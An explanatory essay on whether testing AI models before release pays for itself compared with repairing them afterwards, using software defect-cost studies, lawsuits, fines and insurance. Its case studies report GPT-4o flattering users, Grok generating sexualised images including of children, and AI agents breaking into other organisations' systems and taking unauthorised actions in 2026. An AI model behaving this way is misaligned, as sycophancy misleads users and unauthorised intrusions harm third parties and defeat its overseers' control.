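Software engineers have long taught that a mistake can cost 100 times as much to fix after release as at the start of a project, but the evidence for this rule is weak. If it were true of AI models, a developer would often save money by testing for longer, whatever its rivals did. The rule also covers only the developer's own repair work. With AI, lawsuits and harm to other people usually matter more than the repair, and the developer pays for only part of that harm.

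### Where the figure of 100 comes from

The software engineer Barry Boehm reported in 1976 that mistakes cost more to fix the later they are found, and he popularized the finding in his 1981 book, *Software Engineering Economics*. His data came from large projects at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs. A mistake in the requirements, the description of what a program must do, can spread into hundreds of lines of code and dozens of tests, and fixing it late means redoing all of them. McConnell (2001), in *An Ounce of Prevention*, cites a 1988 paper by Boehm and Philip Papaccio that put the ratio of late to early repair costs at 50 to 200.

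Boehm later qualified the rule. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), he and Basili wrote that late fixes are "often" 100 times more expensive, but that the ratio is closer to 5 for small, noncritical systems. They added that good design can greatly reduce the ratio even in large systems, by confining most fixes to small parts of the program.

In another version of the rule, usually credited to IBM, an error that costs 1 unit to fix during design supposedly costs 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Roger Pressman printed these ratios in a 1987 textbook and said they came from "actual cost data", according to an article in The Register that Slashdot quotes. He cited 1981 course notes from the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". Laurent Bossavit, who investigates the evidence behind software folklore, found that this institute was a training programme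 for IBM's own employees. He concludes in *Rubric*, an online note, that any original data must date from 1981 or earlier and could be as old as 1967. Later writers cited the textbook instead of the course notes, which hid how little evidence supported the figures.

In another *Rubric* note, Bossavit examines a series of repair costs that rises from $139 to $14,102 per defect. Several books and articles attribute these figures to Boehm and Basili's list, which doesn't contain them.

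### A test on 171 projects

The effect could be real even if some famous figures for it are not. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) tested it on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged when each error arose, when they removed it and how long the work took. The table gives median times in minutes.

| Where the error arose | Fixed at the first review | Fixed in integration testing | Fixed in system testing |
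|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Late fixes usually took somewhat longer, but nowhere near 100 times longer. The only statistically clear increase was for errors from the planning stage, which took 8 minutes to fix at the first review and 24 when developers were testing individual pieces of code. Even at the 90th percentile of fix times, requirements errors took only three times as long to fix in system testing as at the first review, 126 minutes compared with 42.

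The study's biggest weakness is that its data stop before release, when the rule predicts the highest costs. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported increases of 40 to 100 times even before delivery, so some increase should have appeared in the new data. That is a good argument against the old curve, but it can't show what a fix costs once customers depend on the product.

The projects were also small, with a median team size of six people and a median length of about two months. All of them used a method designed to catch errors early, which had been developed by the employer of two of the researchers. Repair times varied so much that the study could easily have missed a real doubling. Its results are therefore compatible with Boehm and Basili's ratio of about 5 for small systems, and they provide little evidence about very large ones.

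The rule leaves out the cost of finding errors early. ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* points out that people may be unwilling to read a requirements document but happy to try a running program, so some errors are cheaper to find late.

### What carries over to AI models

A developer that runs its model on its own computers can withdraw a bad version in about a day. The immediate repair is therefore cheaper than it was for software companies in the 1970s, which had to get corrected copies to every customer. But if the developer has published the model's weights, it can't recall the copies, so it can't fully repair the fault at any price.

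The underlying fault can be harder to find and remove than a bug in ordinary code. There may be no faulty line to correct, because the behaviour comes from the training data and what training rewarded. Developers can often add a filter or a short round of further training, but they might have to train the model again if the fault goes back to pretraining.

The software studies suggest that the financial case for prevention depends on the cost of failures, because prevention only breaks even on repair work alone. Boehm and Basili estimated that highly dependable software costs about 50% more to develop than undependable software. It then costs 15% less to maintain than to develop, while undependable software costs 50% more to maintain than to develop. If maintenance has a weight of 70% and development 30%, the undependable program costs 1.35 units per instruction (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1.5) and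 the dependable one about 1.34 (0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1.275).

Boehm and Basili get a different result when they add lost sales, wasted working time and lawsuits. For a system such as commercial billing, they estimate that undependable software then costs its owner about three times as much as dependable software. So the case for prevention depends mostly on how much damage a failure does and who pays for it.

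### What failures have cost so far

#### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff recognised the problem by Sunday, April 27, and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

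The repair probably cost OpenAI very little, though the company has published no figure. The harm to users is unknown. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some asked for advice about their health or relationships.

Prevention would probably have cost OpenAI little too. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy, although its researchers had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but managers released the update because automated tests looked good and a small group of users had liked it. A week of closer investigation might have caught the fault. This would have mainly helped the people who received bad advice, since the repair also cost OpenAI little.

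#### Grok's images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, could ask its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. She links to an estimate of sexualised images of children, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, made from a sample. "At least" is therefore too strong, and some of the images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material, but even a much lower number would be a very serious harm.

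X restricted the tool in January, but IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit images were still on the platform. The company also has no control over copies that users have saved or shared elsewhere.

The British regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). If that revenue were £2 billion, the limit would be £200 million. Ofcom is examining, among other things, whether X reassessed the risks before significantly changing its service, a precaution that costs very little compared with a fine of that size.

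Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the investigation in October, and the European Commission had its own case open in December. X may eventually pay a large fine, but one that arrives a year or more after the harm has less influence on a manager who has to decide this week. The fine also wouldn't compensate the people in the pictures, who would have to sue for themselves.

#### Chatbots and minors

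Several families have sued AI companies after teenagers harmed themselves or died by suicide following long conversations with chatbots. Megan Garcia brought one of the best-known cases in 2024 against Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology. In January 2026 both companies agreed to settle with her and other families on undisclosed terms. Character.AI had already given up some of its business as part of the repair by stopping under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

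In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death. They allege that it rushed GPT-4o through safety tests to launch before Google. If they can prove this, their case would be unusually direct evidence of harm from racing. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. It introduced parental controls the month after the lawsuit began.

These cases don't give a usable average cost because the settlements are secret and nobody knows how many families had a similar claim but never sued. Even a generous settlement also can't undo a death, so most of the harm stays with the family.

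#### Anthropic's pirated books

The best figures come from copyright. In August 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate websites to train its models. The US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the deal on July 20, 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*). The settlement covers 482,460 works, at about $3,000 each before costs and fees. That is four times the $750 minimum that the law usually sets per work, but a jury can award up to $150,000 per work. At that maximum, Anthropic would have owed about $72 billion.

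Judge William Alsup, who handled the case earlier, said Anthropic could have bought the books or obtained them lawfully in another way, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). He had also ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was allowed. Anthropic paid about 155 times the $9.6 million that one copy of every work in the settlement would have cost at an assumed $20 each.

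That comparison makes prevention look too cheap, because Anthropic couldn't have known which books would later qualify for payment. The court found that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, many of them duplicates or outside the terms of the settlement. Seven million books at $20 would have cost $140 million, so repair was about 11 times as expensive as prevention. Buying and scanning books also takes time, and a company that feared falling behind might have thought that saving a few months was worth more than the difference in cost.

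When Anthropic signed the $1.5 billion settlement, the amount exceeded its revenue for the first half of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, it was earning that much in about eight days. It could also spread the payments, with the last $450 million due in September 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*. A fast-growing company can therefore rationally prefer a large bill later to a small delay now. The final amount may change because several people have appealed the approval, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

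Most of the $1.5 billion goes from Anthropic to authors and publishers, so it is a cost to the company but not to society. The work of the lawyers and administrators is a cost to society, and the administrator alone expected to spend about $15 million.

#### The intrusions of 2026

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also hacked four other services, Fortune (2026) reported. According to a later Fortune report (2026), OpenAI paused some of its training and built monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes and automatically pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

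On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a mistake in the setup of another company's test environment. It also describes a separate UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers deliberately gave it internet access.

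Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). If each engineer costs $500,000 a year, their time costs about $19 million a quarter. The features that weren't built could have been worth much more. But Fortune reports that these moves began in April, before the July disclosures, so some of this work was probably prevention rather than repair.

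Properly isolating the test systems might have prevented these intrusions. Delaying a launch would not have, because none of them came from customers using a newly released product.

| Case | Fix | Legal cost to the company | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Full rollback about five days after release began | No figure for this fault alone | Bad advice to an unknown number of people |
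| Grok's images | Restrictions, with explicit images still online in June | UK and EU cases, with fines possible | Sexualised images, including an estimated 23,000 of children |
| Chatbots and minors | Age limits and parental controls | Secret settlements and open lawsuits | Alleged contribution to self-harm and deaths |
| Pirated books | Lawful copies for future training | $1.5 billion | Lost sales or licence fees for authors and publishers |
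| Intrusions | Lost training weeks, new monitoring, reassigned staff | No published total | Break-ins at other organisations, with unpublished losses |

### When prevention pays the company

A precaution pays for a company if

*C* < Δ*p* × *L* × *s*

where *C* is the cost of the precaution, Δ*p* is how far it lowers the probability of a failure, *L* is the total loss if the failure happens, and *s* is the share of that loss the company bears. For society as a whole, *s* is 1.

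Suppose a precaution costs $0.3 billion and lowers the chance of a $10 billion harm by 10 percentage points. It saves society $1 billion on average, or $0.7 billion after its cost. A company that must pay for the precaution but bears only 20% of the harm saves $0.2 billion on average, so it declines. It would accept only if it bore more than 30% of the harm, or if the precaution lowered the chance of harm by more than 15 points. Its managers could be rational, know all the figures and still choose the option that is worse for everyone else.

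Competition can widen this gap, because when customers leave during a delay, the company loses business that mostly goes to its rivals. For example, a company that bears half the harm might also lose $0.4 billion in profit to a competitor if it takes the precaution.

| Who decides | Cost counted | Harm avoided | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $0.3 billion | $1.0 billion | +$0.7 billion |
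| Company that bears 20% | $0.3 billion | $0.2 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| Company that bears 50% | $0.3 billion | $0.5 billion | +$0.2 billion |
| Company that bears 50% and loses profit to a rival | $0.7 billion | $0.5 billion | −$0.2 billion |

In the last case, the precaution would still leave society about $0.7 billion better off, provided that the rival serves customers roughly as well and is no more dangerous. A rule requiring both companies to take the precaution would remove most of the $0.4 billion loss. So a company that says competition makes a precaution too expensive may be right about its own finances, and if it is, that is a reason to adopt a common rule.

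The same rule explains why piracy could look profitable even with a $1.5 billion settlement. Spread over seven million copies, the settlement comes to about $214 each. A developer that could buy a book for $20 would expect to save money by pirating it if it thought the chance of having to pay the $214 was below about 9%.

The rule's weak point is Δ*p*. A developer can estimate the cost of a test fairly well, but nobody has enough experience of serious AI failures to know whether the test lowers their probability by ten percentage points or by a tenth of a point. Executives who want to launch and campaigners who want a delay can therefore each choose an estimate that supports their position.

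### The launches nobody remembers

Famous failures are a biased sample, because launches that skip precautions and go well don't become case studies. A company pays for a precaution at every launch but saves money only at the few that would have failed. If a $20 million precaution at each of 100 launches prevents one $1.5 billion failure, the company spends $2 billion to save $1.5 billion. At $10 million a launch, it saves a net $0.5 billion. The ratio of 155 for Anthropic's books would be a poor guide to whether the precaution is worth buying at either price.

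OpenAI said it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, and it withdrew one, so the failure rate was roughly one in five. That rate is high, but OpenAI could reverse the fault in days, and five launches are too few to predict how often future updates will fail.

There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because people who followed bad advice from a chatbot may never connect the result with an update, and companies rarely publish their near misses. Precautions that work don't make the news either. A register of all major releases, including uneventful ones, would provide better evidence. It would list the tests each release received and any problems in the following year.

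### Learning through release

Early release has sometimes been very successful, as it was for ChatGPT, which often invented facts at first. But success stories are a biased sample too, and someone who looked only at ChatGPT would think that users always forgive such faults. Two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific writing with similar faults, but withdrew the public demonstration after three days because the model produced convincing nonsense.

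The better argument for early release is that developers can't foresee every fault. Boehm and Basili accept that some rework is unavoidable, because people discover what they need from a program by using early versions. OpenAI likewise said that real-world use helps it find subtle problems. It also said it had not fully appreciated how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI could not have learned this as clearly from laboratory tests as it did from millions of conversations.

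The GPT-4o case only partly supports this argument, because some testers had noticed something wrong before the release. Asking a small group of users whether they liked the update was also a poor way to detect flattery, since flattery tends to please people.

A small release can reveal much of what a full release would, with less harm, if the developer measures the right thing. Suppose a fault would do 100 units of harm in a full release. Trying the model on 1% of users first would do 1 unit. If the trial had a 70% chance of revealing the fault, the expected harm would fall to 31 units (1 from the trial, plus 30% of 100). If the trial measured only whether users liked the model, and so had no chance of revealing the fault, the expected harm would be 101 units. After the rollback, OpenAI said it planned to add an "alpha" phase for some updates, so that volunteers could report problems before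 a general release.

Repair after release is a reasonable policy for faults that do a little harm to each of many people and that the developer can reverse, such as a problem with a chatbot's tone. It is dangerous when one user could cause a disaster, for example with a chatbot's knowledge of biological weapons, because even 1% of ChatGPT's users in April 2025 was five million people. It doesn't work at all for a model whose weights are already public.

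### Liability and insurance

Liability law makes a company pay for harm it causes to others, which raises its share of the loss. In the example of the $10 billion harm, increasing that share from 20% to 40% would raise the company's saving from $0.2 billion to $0.4 billion. The company would then pay for the $0.3 billion precaution without the law having to specify which tests to run.

How much liability raises the share depends on whether victims can prove their case. The authors could identify their books on a list, and the law set a minimum payment for each, so suing was worthwhile even though one lost sale is worth very little. A family suing over a death has to show that a chatbot contributed to it, even though the death may have had several causes. Someone harmed by a criminal who used several AI models might never learn which one helped. If only half of those with a good claim win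 full compensation, a nominal share of 40% falls to 20%, and the company declines the precaution again.

Lawmakers can make it easier to claim compensation. A revised European Union directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and its maker can be liable even if it wasn't careless. The directive applies to products that go on sale from December 9, 2026, and covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not every kind of financial loss. In the United States, the judge in Garcia's case allowed her to argue that Character.AI's app was a defective product, but the case was settled, so the argument won't be tested at trial.

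Liability also stops working when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. If Anthropic caused a $1 trillion disaster and had no other assets to sell, its $131 billion in hand would cover only about 13% of the loss. To address this, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed awarding extra damages after smaller accidents that show a company was risking a disaster too large to compensate. The Hugging Face break-in might qualify, although a court would have to guess how much worse it could have been.

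If companies had to pay for all the harm their models cause, they might withhold models that do more good than harm, because users often gain more from a model than they pay for it. This matters most for ordinary uses, such as medical information, where mistakes and benefits are both common.

Insurance can strengthen or weaken the effect of liability. Suppose a company is liable for $4 billion of the $10 billion harm, and the precaution lowers the chance of failure from 15% to 5%. If an insurer covers the whole $4 billion and charges only its expected payout, taking the precaution would cut the premium from $0.6 billion to $0.2 billion. The company would save $0.4 billion, so it would buy the precaution. But an insurer that couldn't check whether the company had taken the precaution would have to charge the same premium either way, and the company would gain nothing from being careful. Outside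 evaluators could therefore help insurers as well as regulators.

The insurance market for the largest AI risks barely exists. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though another of its sources said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 3% of a $10 billion harm. Insurers have few past claims to base premiums on, and one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of their customers at once. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus about a catastrophic incident that it might be unable to insure against, according to the International Business Times.

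American law deals with a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring each plant to carry private insurance and all operators to contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. It also limits the operators' total liability, so the public still bears the risk of the worst accidents. A shared fund for frontier AI would give every developer a financial reason to watch its rivals' safety, because it would have to help pay for their mistakes.
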